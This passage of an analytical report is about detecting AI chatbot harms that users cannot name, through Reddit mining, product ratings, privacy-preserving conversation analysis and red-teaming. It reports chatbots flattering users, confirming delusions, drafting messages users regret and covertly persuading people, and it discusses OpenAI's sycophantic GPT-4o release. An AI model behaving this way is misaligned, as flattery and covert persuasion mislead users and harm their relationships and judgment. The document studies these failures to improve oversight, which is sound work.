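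The method depends on detailed reports. In the largest of the four clusters, the average report had 14.6 terms, compared with three or four in the common clusters. The software couldn't find a pattern in the invented chatbot example, because each report there has only one code. It would need several codes for each report, or the text itself.

People also had to read the cases to see how serious they were. One account described a girl who missed a lot of school and sometimes slept 12 to 20 hours a day, yet her report was labeled "non-serious".

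Chandler and colleagues then calculated a PRR for the combination of symptoms rather than for a single code. Among girls and young women aged 9 to 25, the combination appeared in 596 of 45,780 reports on HPV vaccines and 175 of 32,839 reports on other vaccines, a ratio of 2.44. Excluding Japan and Denmark, where the syndromes had received the most publicity, lowered the ratio only to 2.28.

None of this shows that the vaccines caused the symptoms, and Chandler and colleagues described a causal link as uncertain. The European Medicines Agency had reviewed POTS and the pain syndrome in 2015 and concluded that the evidence did not suggest the vaccines caused either. *A Pocket Manual for Human Papillomavirus Vaccines* states that manufacturers have distributed more than 270 million doses, with no data suggesting severe reactions directly linked to vaccination. POTS still gives the strongest signal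 in American reports from 2006 to 2024, according to *Adverse events following HPV vaccine*, which warns that this reflects how people report and does not imply a cause.

A cluster can form because many girls had the same reaction to the vaccine, because headaches and tiredness are common at the age when they get it, or because worried parents and doctors had heard what to look for. Ward, Thorsen and colleagues (2019) found the last explanation plausible enough to design a study of Danish reports around it, *A cluster analysis of serious adverse event reports*. A mistaken alarm can also do harm, and vaccination rates in Denmark had already dropped sharply. Anyone who finds a cluster of complaints about a chatbot should therefore interview the people who complained and wait for other evidence before announcing a new harm.

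### Half a million Reddit posts

People also complain about AI in places where nobody has to choose a code. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to look for AI harms in 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The researchers, from Google and the University of Edinburgh, wanted categories that came from users' posts instead of from experts.

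They wrote instructions for the model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, and refined them on posts they had labelled by hand. They then used the model to find the 1,000 forums where AI harms came up most often. To be kept, a post from these forums had to be at least 50 words long, refer explicitly to an AI tool, and describe a harm or a distressing fear of one. The model kept about 575,000 posts and summarised each in two or three sentences.

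The model built the categories in three stages. First, it extracted short concepts from the summaries, such as "API token leaks" and "sycophancy and excessive agreement", averaging almost five per post. Next, it merged similar concepts in batches of 200 until about 43,000 remained. Finally, it received the 20,000 most common in a single prompt and arranged them in a two-level hierarchy of 12 categories and 47 subcategories. It then returned to the full posts and assigned each to one or more of these. The whole analysis cost about $3,500 in computing.

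The paper reports 1.6 million extracted concepts, but five for each of 575,000 posts would be nearly 2.9 million. The lower total matches an earlier run on twelve months of data, which covered about 327,000 posts. If the categories came from that run, harms that people began to discuss in the last six months of data were less likely to get a category.

This selection of subcategories gives an idea of the range.

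| Subcategory | Posts |
|---|---|
| Low-severity annoyances and minor inconveniences | 99,458 |
| Anxiety and existential distress about AI | 40,959 |
| Unfair algorithmic management of gig workers | 34,023 |
| Addiction, dependency and over-reliance | 19,100 |
| Runaway actions by autonomous agents | 8,933 |
| Grief from losing an AI companion | 8,477 |
| Bias in automated hiring | 5,380 |

These figures count posts, not injured people, and many of the posts describe fears. One user had told a chatbot about intrusive thoughts, deleted the account, and was terrified that the police would see the conversations.

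Two of the researchers compared the Reddit categories with the AI Risk Repository, a widely used list compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from published research. The categories fully covered 13 of the repository's 24 types of risk, partly covered 8 and missed 3: the concentration of power, environmental damage, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. Rowe and colleagues found some posts on these themes, but too few for a category. Over 70 per cent of the posts concerned harm to the writer, and people posting about their own lives rarely have reason to mention the concentration of power.

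Conversely, the Reddit categories included several harms that the MIT list does not separately identify. Delivery drivers complained about pay algorithms they could not predict. Employees described managers who did not know what AI could do but ordered them to use it, leaving staff to correct the results. Complaints about exaggerated claims for AI, many of them about workplaces, made up a steadily growing share of the posts. Some of the other additions only divide a known harm more finely. The Reddit study splits the MIT list's entry for loss of privacy into four, which may help a company decide what to fix but does not identify a new harm.

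### Grief for a chatbot

The most distinctive finding is grief over losing an AI companion. About 1.5 per cent of the posts described such grief after a company withdrew a model or changed its personality. More than half of these posts came from three forums, two about ChatGPT and one about Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Rowe and colleagues found no direct equivalent in any expert list they reviewed. The closest MIT entry, on over-reliance, is about depending on a system too much, whereas these people suffered when it was taken away.

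Weekly counts show two large peaks. The first came in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, a model that many users had grown attached to. OpenAI soon brought it back after protests. The second came in February 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o permanently. Smaller peaks followed Character.AI's restrictions on users under 18 in October 2025 and its removal of older models in spring 2026.

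One user wrote, in the researchers' paraphrase, "My grief lives in a little corner of my heart." Another did not want an AI friend but missed the old model's tone, objected to people calling such customers delusional, and thought users should be able to choose the tone they preferred. A category with "grief" in its name fits the first post much better than the second. A farewell period and a copy of old conversations might comfort the first user, but the second wants the product back.

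The timing of the peaks is good evidence that the withdrawals prompted the posts, because no other explanation accounts so easily for a sudden rise in the week a particular model disappeared. The timing is weaker evidence that this kind of monitoring detects harm early. Rowe and colleagues say the effects were visible in their data within days, but they ran the analysis in August 2026, a year after the first peak. OpenAI had reversed its decision long before then because users complained directly. The method would be more useful for a harm that builds up slowly and never prompts a public protest.

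### How many posts the filter missed

Rowe and colleagues report that their filter had a recall of 0.97, meaning that it caught 97 per cent of the posts about AI harm, but this figure depends on an unrepresentative sample. Two researchers read 50 posts that the filter had kept and 50 that it had rejected. They judged that 35 of the kept posts and 1 of the rejected posts described AI harm, so the filter had caught 35 of the 36 harm posts in the sample.

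In the full collection, however, rejected posts outnumber kept ones by about nine to one, so each mistake among them counts for much more. The calculation can be redone with the true proportions:

- Kept posts that describe AI harm: 70 per cent of 575,000, or about 402,000.
- Rejected posts that describe AI harm: 2 per cent of about 5.1 million, or about 102,000.
- Recall: 402,000 / (402,000 + 102,000), or about 0.80.

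By this estimate, the filter missed one harm post in five, but the true figure could be quite different because the estimate depends on a single post. With one error in 50, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 0.05 to 10.6 per cent, which gives a range for recall of 0.42 to 0.99. Reading 2,000 rejected posts would narrow that range. If 40 of them described harm, for instance, it would run from about 0.74 to 0.85.

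If 30 per cent of the kept posts do not describe AI harm, the data also contains about 170,000 irrelevant posts. The researchers accepted this because they expected the later sorting to remove them. But the results table has only 21,629 posts under "Other", so most of the irrelevant posts are probably in named categories, where they inflate the totals.

Even a perfect score on this test would not show that the software can detect unnamed harm. Recall measures how well the software agrees with two researchers about which posts describe harm. If the software rejects a post about something that neither researcher recognises as harm, the test counts the rejection as a success.

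### Who is missing

Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and they expect older people, women, people who do not speak English and marginalised groups to be underrepresented. On Fricker's account, these are largely the people most likely to suffer a harm that has no name, so researchers who search Reddit are probably looking where such harms are least common.

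Relatives, who may notice changes that users miss, are also scarce in the data, since most of the posts are about the writer.

The filter's rules exclude more people. Half of the patients' descriptions in the British Yellow Card study had 45 words or fewer, so a 50-word minimum would have removed more than half of them. People who cannot say what is wrong often write little, although the minimum makes sense for a researcher who wants posts with enough detail to classify. Neil's first answer has 22 words, so the minimum would exclude it. A rule that requires an explicit reference to an AI tool could also exclude it, because Neil calls the chatbot "it".

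The requirement to mention AI excludes a larger group, people who have not connected their trouble with AI. Someone might write at length in a forum about insomnia or divorce and mention only in passing, or not at all, that they talk to a chatbot until three in the morning. No filter can detect chatbot use that a post doesn't mention. But a researcher could collect posts from forums about sleep or marriage and read those that mention AI as a minor detail, which the present instructions would probably reject. AI companies also have users' private conversations, which contain much that people would never post.

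A fairer sample would draw on other sources, such as forums in other languages, app reviews, helpline calls and trade union advice desks. Rowe and colleagues designed the software to work on any of these, but they have not tested it systematically in languages other than English. Translation may also lose odd phrasing that would have caught a reader's attention.

### When software rewrites the account

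A language model used to find harms that people lack concepts for may lack those concepts too, because it learned from existing text, to which some groups have contributed far more than others. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) uses the term "generative hermeneutical ignorance" for cases where such a system lacks the interpretive frameworks to understand people's experiences. The model may then erase or distort marginalised people's experiences while repeating the views that are most common online. Because its output is fluent and seems objective, readers may trust it more than the people it describes.

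They make a philosophical argument with examples and do not measure how often a model misreads complaints. But misreading could have happened in the Reddit study, where the model summarised each post, reduced the summary to a few short concepts, and merged those concepts to remove differences in wording. An analyst looking for unnamed harm needs to keep differences like the paroxetine patients' "electric head".

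Neil complained that his messages were "like getting letters from the council". A model could reasonably summarise this as "AI-written messages sound impersonal" and put it under minor annoyances about style. The summary would be accurate, but it would leave out the distance between him and his sister.

The later stages tend to exclude rare concepts. The prompt that created the categories left out more than half of the 43,000 merged concepts because they appeared in too few posts. A new harm is rare at first, so this rule is likely to remove it when early detection would be most valuable. The categories are also less independent of expert opinion than they seem. The researchers did not show the model any existing list of harms when it built them, but its source summaries were partly based on codes that drew on earlier classifications. The model was also trained on much of the internet, which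 probably included many articles about AI risk.

Rowe and colleagues checked a sample of 100 summaries and found that 93 described a harm that was in the post and 96 included the main one. But a summary can pass both tests and still replace an unfamiliar description with a familiar one. The two human judges agreed on the final categories only 72 per cent of the time before discussion, which suggests that many posts have no obviously correct label. The researchers concede that they cannot know how a human team would have divided up the same material.

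To reduce the risk, the software could store a short phrase from the original post beside every concept, and analysts could look for unusual phrases that recur before any merging. They could also repeat the sorting with a different model and read the posts that the two models sort differently. They should read some of the rare concepts that were left out. Above all, they should show a draft category to people whose posts are in it and ask whether it describes what happened to them.

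The public version of the Reddit data will contain only summaries written by a model, so that nobody can trace the people who wrote the posts, who did not agree to take part in research. Outsiders who later want to re-read the collection with a new category in mind will therefore have only the model's wording. As a compromise, the original team could store the posts securely and let approved researchers search them.

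The "Other" category and the "low-severity annoyances" subcategory deserve a closer reading. Rowe and colleagues do not discuss "Other", although it holds more than twice as many posts as the category for grief. Much of it may be irrelevant. "Low-severity annoyances" is the largest subcategory of all. The researchers consider such complaints a low priority for policymakers, and most of them surely are trivial. But somebody who does not yet understand a harm may describe it as a small irritation, as Louisa did in Ithaca when she decided that a job made her uptight. One person could read a random sample of a few hundred posts from each in about a week.

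### Had nobody named these harms?

Most people in the Reddit data could say what had happened to them. Those who lost a companion wrote about grief and knew which company to blame. The drivers knew that an algorithm set their pay, and called it deceptive. The gap here is therefore mainly that institutions had not taken up what users were already saying to one another. The study's main achievement is to show it to them.

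Some posts seem to come from an earlier stage, when the writer has noticed something odd and wants to know whether others have too. One driver accepted an order at 2.45, was told to collect it by 2.43, and then received a penalty for lateness. The driver asked whether the system knew the time and whether anyone else had seen this. A job applicant spent nearly an hour recording answers to a dark screen, received a rejection within five minutes, and could only guess that software had judged facial expressions and tone of voice. These people can describe what happened but do not know what kind of problem it is, or whether it happened only to them.

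Such posts are probably the best place in the data to look for unnamed harm. They should be fairly easy to find, because the model had already recorded each writer's apparent purpose, such as seeking advice or raising awareness. An analyst could take the posts whose writers ask whether others have had the same experience, group them by the events they describe, and read the replies to see whether other people recognise the experience and what they start to call it. The present study left out all comments because its data included only some of them, so it missed the conversations in which a name might have emerged.

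None of these searches will find people who feel a harm but cannot describe even one event, although a survey about sleep and mood may still reach them.

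## Reading product feedback when users like what harms them

Feedback signals mostly measure whether people are pleased, so they can miss harms that users enjoy. They are more useful when a harm feels bad, because someone who cannot describe it might still click a thumbs-down.

### What the signals measure

A thumbs rating records how satisfied a user felt when they clicked. A preference comparison records which of two answers somebody liked better. Developers use many of these comparisons to train a preference model, a program that predicts which answer people would choose, and then train the chatbot to give answers that score well. Usage figures count messages, visits and returning customers.

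Neil, the invented user who drafts messages to his sister with a chatbot, shows how ratings, choices between replies, and usage data can all mislead. He would probably give each calm, fair draft a thumbs-up. If offered two replies, he might well pick the one that says he is being more than reasonable. His usage goes up as he stops phoning his sister and texts her instead. The company would count him as a satisfied customer until he complained.

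Ratings also come too early for a slow harm, because each covers one conversation and the damage may take months. A user who never recognises the harm has no reason to click thumbs-down. The mood of a conversation is no better a guide. Anthropic studied people who used its chatbot, Claude, for coaching, counselling or companionship, and found that they sounded more positive as the conversation went on. Both good advice and flattery would have that effect.

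### How to study private conversations without reading them

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this problem. The team, led by Sharma, who worked at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They studied how often a chatbot might lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so they measured the potential for these distortions rather than confirmed harm.

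Their method has four steps.

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as requests to fix computer code. In a test, it kept almost 90 per cent of the conversations that mattered.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each distortion. It also rated four circumstances that might make distortion more likely: vulnerability, attachment to the chatbot, dependence on it, and treating it as an authority.
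3. The same model wrote a short description of what the user and the chatbot had done.
4. Software turned each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions had similar numbers, and sorted them into groups. The method, k-means clustering, repeatedly moves each description to the group it fits best, much as the software in the HPV vaccine study did with reports. A model then summarised each group, with made-up phrases to illustrate it in place of users' exact words.

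The grouping follows a tool that Anthropic introduced in *Clio* (2024). *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker might extract private information from the tool's summaries, and it describes the tool's safeguards. A model removes identifying details, the tool drops small groups (for example, those with fewer than 50 conversations), and another model checks each summary for anything that could identify a person.

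Dropping small groups would hide a new harm that had affected only thirty people. The classifiers also detect only distortions that the researchers had already defined, although grouping can still reveal patterns they did not expect. The researchers had designed one classifier to find users who treated Claude as a master, but some of the groups contained the reverse, users who made Claude call them "Master".

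### How common the distortions were

The table gives the severe-case rates from Anthropic's summary of the study and the number of conversations Sharma and colleagues used to examine each type.

| Potential for | What a severe case looks like | Severe cases | Moderate or severe conversations examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 | 7,200 |
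| Value judgement distortion | The user routinely leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | 1 in 2,100 | 7,883 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | 13,172 |

About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, even the small fraction with severe reality distortion potential would come to about 76,000.

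The risk depended heavily on the topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with under 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

In the reality cases, Claude seldom invented facts. More often it was sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering users instead of questioning them. Some users believed that relatives and intelligence services were persecuting them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". In the value cases, it called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". In the action cases, it wrote complete romantic messages, including emojis, and told users how many hours to wait before sending them. Users usually asked for these responses, with questions like "am I wrong?" and "what should I say?"

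The rates are rough, and the researchers advise against treating the results as precise. They report that over 95 per cent of the model's ratings came within one level of a human's, but with only four levels that is a lenient test. A model that always answered "mild" would pass it for every conversation except the severe ones. The researchers also noticed that the summaries did not always match the conversations.

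### What users thought of these conversations

To find out whether users disliked such conversations, the researchers ran the same analysis on 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8 per cent of the ratings were thumbs-up. For each of the three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher thumbs-up rate than that average. The pattern held across topics, so people's greater enjoyment of talking about their lives than fixing code does not fully explain it.

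A company that looks for harm among its thumbs-down ratings would therefore be looking in the wrong place. Suppose that 4 per cent of rated conversations have this potential and that 85 per cent of those get a thumbs-up. They would then make up 4.3 per cent of the conversations users liked and 3.0 per cent of those they disliked, so a random sample of rated conversations would typically contain a higher proportion of them than the disliked conversations do.

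Trends in ratings can mislead in the same way. The monthly thumbs-up rate rose from 75.7 per cent in October 2024 to 83.7 per cent a year later. Over roughly the same period, the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose, which anyone who watched only the ratings would have missed. A real improvement could explain both increases, since a chatbot that makes fewer coding mistakes gets fewer complaints about code, which leaves personal conversations as a larger share of those rated. The researchers could not establish the cause.

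Usage data didn't reveal the problem either. In months when a larger share of rated conversations concerned mental health, a larger share of those conversations also had potential for distortion (a correlation of 0.92 over about 14 months). Any two things that both rise for a year will correlate strongly, so this is poor evidence that distortion attracts users, but it did not drive them away.

To study preference comparisons, the researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented conversations, chosen because they tended to draw out distorting answers. Claude wrote up to 32 answers to each, and the preference model selected the one it scored highest. The share of distorting answers among those selected hardly changed as the number of options grew, which suggests that the model neither favoured nor penalised distortion much. Training with this model would probably not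 make the problem much worse, but it would not fix it. Raw thumbs ratings look like a more dangerous guide, and OpenAI's overly flattering GPT-4o update of 2025 is the best-known example of the risk.

The ratings have three limitations. First, each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user may have liked the recipe at the start and barely noticed what the AI said about their marriage. Second, users chose whether to rate, and people are more likely to do so when a conversation goes unusually well or badly. Third, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, which they might have liked even better. The ratings do show that distortion did not put users off enough to lower their scores.

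### "It wasn't me"

Once users appear to have acted on what Claude wrote, ratings fall well below the average for distortion of actions and value judgements but stay above it for reality distortion.

The low ratings for actions come with regret. Users had sent messages drafted by Claude to partners, former partners and relatives, and came back to the conversation upset. The summaries include phrases such as "it wasn't me", "I regretted it instantly" and "you made me do stupid things". Some of the messages had led to rejection or a worse quarrel. "It wasn't me" comes close to describing a harm that users have no name for. The message may have been polite and accurate, and the user can say only that it wasn't theirs. Neil's sister noticed the same thing as a recipient when she compared his texts to letters from the council.

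Users who had taken on false beliefs wrote things like "you've opened my eyes". Some of them ended relationships, lost money or prepared public announcements, and most went on believing. They gave high ratings, as one would expect from people who think a chatbot has helped them discover the truth.

Anthropic summarises the first pattern as users tending to rate these exchanges poorly when they seem to have acted on them, but this goes further than the evidence. The researchers often identified a distorted action by the user's regret, so they had largely selected people who were already unhappy. Someone who sent a drafted message and was glad of it would probably not be in the group. The low ratings confirm that people who express regret also click thumbs-down, but not how many people who follow a chatbot's advice come to regret it.

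Such cases were rare in the December conversations. About 270 conversations (0.018 per cent) showed signs of distorted action, and about 720 (0.048 per cent) showed signs that users had adopted false beliefs. These are probably underestimates, since a person who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

### Can people sense an influence they do not see?

An experiment on political persuasion offers a cleaner test, because the researchers knew who had been exposed to what. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. With some of them, chosen at random, the chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against their opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.

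Their opinions barely moved, but they seemed to notice something. On a five-point scale, they rated the chatbot 0.13 points higher than the control group did for "trying to persuade" them and 0.12 points higher for "feeling biased". They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Yet they trusted it just as much and sent about as many messages. Direct questions about influence showed a difference between the groups that trust and usage did not, although usage was a weak test because the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week.

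A difference of 0.13 is equivalent to one person in eight moving up by a single point. It was barely statistically significant, and the participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasion, so they may have been more alert than ordinary users. But four in ten never had a conversation in which the chatbot raised the subject, so the average may understate how much the others noticed. The researchers could detect the effect only by comparing a large group with another that had used an unmodified chatbot, not by reading one user's answers.

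### Better ways to ask

These findings suggest four additions to ordinary feedback. The evidence for them is uneven.

A company can collect delayed ratings by picking conversations at random and asking users about them later. For a drafted message, it only needs to wait a few days before asking, "Did you send it, and are you glad you did?" For a habit, it should wait several weeks and ask about life outside the product, such as whether the user now sees more or less of other people. To measure what the delay changes, the company can decide at random whom to ask immediately and whom to ask later. It should also contact people who have stopped using the product, and keep the topic out of any notification that a partner might see.

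Sharma and colleagues recommend periodic check-ins and training on long-term outcomes, but they tested neither. Velez and colleagues show that questioning people repeatedly is practical, at least with paid volunteers, since their weekly analyses included between 2,328 and 2,668 of the 3,160 participants. But in another of their experiments, people discussed social media with a chatbot that praised it. Their opinions shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later. A user who answers a delayed question may therefore still see the matter as the chatbot presented it.

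One proposal is to add a third button beside the two thumbs, labelled "I can't say what, but something is off". Users wouldn't have to explain why they pressed it, though they could add an explanation or agree to a call. The persuasion experiment lends the idea some indirect support, because people seemed to sense an influence too slight to change their behaviour, but they were answering specific questions about bias and persuasion. With a vaguer button, many clicks would come from people annoyed by slow replies or a new layout. The button is useful only if those who press it are more likely than others to express regret or stop using the product within a few months, which a trial could test.

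It helps to interview a random sample of users as well as those who complain, because complainers have already noticed a problem, and users who gave a thumbs-up may have the more serious one. Sharma and colleagues list interviews as future work, so we don't yet know how users would describe these conversations.

At most about 2 per cent of the December conversations had moderate or severe potential for distortion, so 200 interviews chosen at random would include no more than about four such cases, compared with about sixteen if all 200 came from conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The company could interview more people from high-risk topics and then weight the results to represent all users. It should ask everyone the same open questions so that interviewers do not steer users the software has flagged.

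Searching for regret has the most evidence behind it, since it found the users who wrote "it wasn't me". As designed, though, it would miss many unnamed harms. The model was instructed to count regret only if the user linked it to something the AI had influenced, and to ignore it if the user blamed their own choice or their circumstances. That rule excludes irrelevant cases, but it also excludes everyone who has not made the connection. It would have excluded Wendy Sanford, who took her depression after childbirth for a personal failing. Analysts could collect such cases separately and read a sample.

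They could also search a user's later conversations, where regret is more likely to appear than in the original one. That would require linking conversations over months, which is far more intrusive than anything in the December study, so a company should do it only with the user's consent. Any search for regret will miss people who still believe what the chatbot told them.

### Who decides whether the user was harmed?

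An analyst who treats a thumbs-up as possible evidence of harm claims to know better than the user, and sometimes the user is right. In one invented test conversation, a person with a report due at five has not eaten by one o'clock and asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". One reply orders the user to eat and then work for 45 minutes. Another gives much the same advice but adds that the user knows the situation best, and ends by asking what sounds more doable. The researchers classed the first reply as disempowering, but the preference model scored it far higher (0.838 against −0.139), and many tired, hungry people would also prefer it.

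Sharma and colleagues accept much of this objection. They write that deference is not harmful in itself, that high ratings may reflect a robust desire to defer, and that in a crisis a user's safety should come before their empowerment. They also believe that people must discover their own values, so even a well-meaning AI can disempower people by replacing their values with its own. By the same reasoning, an analyst who declares somebody's choice inauthentic can also disempower that person.

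The objection is weaker when the dispute is about facts. If a chatbot tells a man that his neighbours work for an intelligence agency, his satisfaction has no bearing on whether they do. But facts and values are sometimes hard to separate. The study lists tarot readings among the ways a chatbot can distort reality, yet some people who ask for one don't believe any of it and want a prompt for reflection.

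Analysts can avoid overruling users by letting them judge later whether they were harmed. If a woman regrets sending a message, the analyst can rely on her judgment in calling it a harm. If she is still glad a month afterwards, the analyst should normally not call it one. This works reasonably well for single decisions but has several weaknesses.

Regret is a misleading measure of harm from false beliefs, since most users who had adopted them remained convinced. It is also unreliable when the chatbot has gradually changed what a person cares about, because the person answering has already changed. Sharma and colleagues compare this to people who lose themselves in a relationship and realise it only years later. Regret can also depend on luck, since an honest message that ends in rejection may cause more regret than a manipulative one that succeeds.

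Later approval is more convincing if the user has learned something in the meantime. Suppose Neil described a quarrel to the chatbot from his sister's point of view, and it said that she, too, had been more than reasonable. He would then have a comparison that private conversations normally don't provide. If he still valued the chatbot's opinion of his conduct, an analyst would have little reason to object. A break from the product, or a talk with a friend who knows both sides, might serve the same purpose. Nobody has yet tested whether such steps change people's ratings.

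Even if he approved, his sister never agreed to get letters from the council. Many of the messages in the study went to partners and relatives, and a user cannot consent to harm on their behalf.

An analyst also needs more certainty to change how the chatbot answers everyone than to read a sample of well-rated conversations or ask users a question, because only the change overrules users. Companies already make such changes. In a later analysis of people seeking guidance, Anthropic found sycophantic answers in 9 per cent of conversations overall and 25 per cent of those about relationships. The company built training examples from the situations that produced these answers, and the rate for relationships halved between two versions of Claude. A less intrusive change would be for the chatbot to ask whether the user wants a verdict or help thinking the matter through. Someone who only wants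 to be told to eat lunch could still get a straight answer.

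## Red-teaming for harms that are on no list

Unlike surveys, complaints and ratings, red-teaming might catch a harm before release, even one that users would enjoy or never report. But most testers start from a list of harms that somebody has already named. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming inside organisations, describes how teams use risk taxonomies (classified lists of harms) and threat models (descriptions of who might cause harm, and how) to decide what to look for and which users to consider. Lists make the work manageable and let a company compare one model with the next, but they also lead testers to overlook harms that the lists leave out.

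### A remark that fits no category

Egal and Taskin (2026) document one such gap in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*. They collected 174 category definitions from 17 safety taxonomies and child-safety benchmarks (standard sets of tests), including some from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Thirty definitions were too vague to classify. The other 144 divide as follows.

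| What the definition describes | Categories |
|---|---|
| The model's output | 104 |
| The user's intent | 25 |
| The user's state, or the effect on the user | 15 |

Ten of the last 15 concern harm from the AI system, one concerns self-harm, two concern children giving away personal information, and two leave the source of harm open. None of the 144 covers a child who tells a chatbot that another person is hurting them. Several lists include child abuse, but as something a model must not describe or encourage.

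Egal and Taskin give the example of a girl who asks for help with her volcano homework and mentions that her arm hurts, because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. A chatbot that only explains volcanoes has written nothing these lists prohibit. KORA, a benchmark developed with help from more than 30 child-safety specialists, has a category for domestic harm and neglect, but its definition also covers only what the model must not write.

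The two researchers wrote five messages based on studies of how children disclose abuse, and sent each to six public chatbots in August 2026. None of the 30 replies contained the open, non-leading question that child interviewers recommend after a partial disclosure. The chatbots did best on the message in which a child described abuse of a named friend and asked how to keep it secret, where all six recognised the harm. But this result is the least certain, because the researchers' initial scores differed on all six of those replies and on none of the others.

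Adults have long had the concept of child abuse, so this gap is in the testers' list, not in the language. The child may have a weaker grasp of the concept, since children often ask whether what is happening to them is normal. Adding a category would not be enough. Children complain harmlessly about their parents all the time, and a sensitive detector could refer thousands of families to overstretched child-protection services. Existing detectors can only block, filter or refuse, which would silence the child, and an alert to a parent might reach the abuser. Egal and Taskin therefore want companies to measure how their chatbots respond before anyone builds a detector.

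### The model that "felt" slightly off

A gap in the tests also helps explain why OpenAI released an overly flattering update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025. The update also endorsed users' doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened.

The problem began in training. OpenAI trains its models to score well on several reward signals, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

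Before the launch, the company got generally good results from its offline tests, which use prepared questions, and from an A/B test, which compared a small number of users on the new version with others on the old one. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and no test at that stage measured sycophancy. Staff also talked to the model at length, which the company calls "vibe checks", and some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

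OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable numbers and chose to launch. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. It later called the launch "the wrong call" and wrote that the testers had noticed a blind spot in its other checks. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had conceded that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

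Accounts differ over how vague the testers' warning was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers worried more about tone and style. For the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Three of them recalled that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal chat channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. The team thought the new version was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. If so, the testers already had a name for the problem but lacked a number to set against the A/B results, although Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

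The two accounts call for different remedies. Testers who have only a feeling that something is wrong need help describing it, while those who have described a problem and lost the argument need a rule that obliges managers to act.

The rollback was also incomplete. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. Comparing versions, like comparing chatbots, cannot reveal a fault they share. Other signs had appeared that month, when Altman and his colleagues received puzzling emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

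### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI promised that qualitative signs of problems with a model's behaviour could now block its launch, even when A/B test results look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release.

The published changes since then are mainly new measurements. OpenAI listed reduced sycophancy among the advances in GPT-5, GPT-4o's successor. In October 2025 it updated the model after working with more than 170 mental health experts, and reported in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) that unsatisfactory responses had fallen by 65 to 80 per cent. At the same time, it created test sets for emotional reliance and mental health.

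An outside audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), confirmed that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and reinforced delusions less, though substantial problems remained. Results differed greatly between the ordinary chat window and the API, the interface for programmers that most automated tests use. A company may therefore be testing something that behaves differently from what its users see.

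OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes another conflict between tests, which the company faced in August 2026. OpenAI had begun using simulated users, programs that play a person in difficulty and respond to whatever the model writes. In these conversations, the share of replies about self-harm that broke OpenAI's policy tripled, from 3.3 per cent for the previous model to 9.9 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The conversations were deliberately difficult, so these rates do not describe normal use. OpenAI said that trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses. It released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy.

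As in April 2025, OpenAI launched despite a warning because results from real users were reassuring. This time it had measured bad responses instead of users' approval, which is a much better reason for going ahead. But a trial with few suicidal users would also show no increase in bad responses, so the result is reassuring only if the trial was large enough. The published report has no section on testers' impressions, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether a qualitative warning would have stopped the launch.

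The lists of harms to test for have grown, but they still have gaps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which no single message reveals what a user intends but the whole conversation does. Its tests for users under 18 cover six subjects: sexual content, eating disorders, emotional reliance, self-harm, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. None of these is abuse by another person. OpenAI also trains the model to encourage teenagers who need support to turn to parents, teachers and other trusted people. This is good advice unless a parent is the one harming the teenager.

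### Testers with experience of the harm

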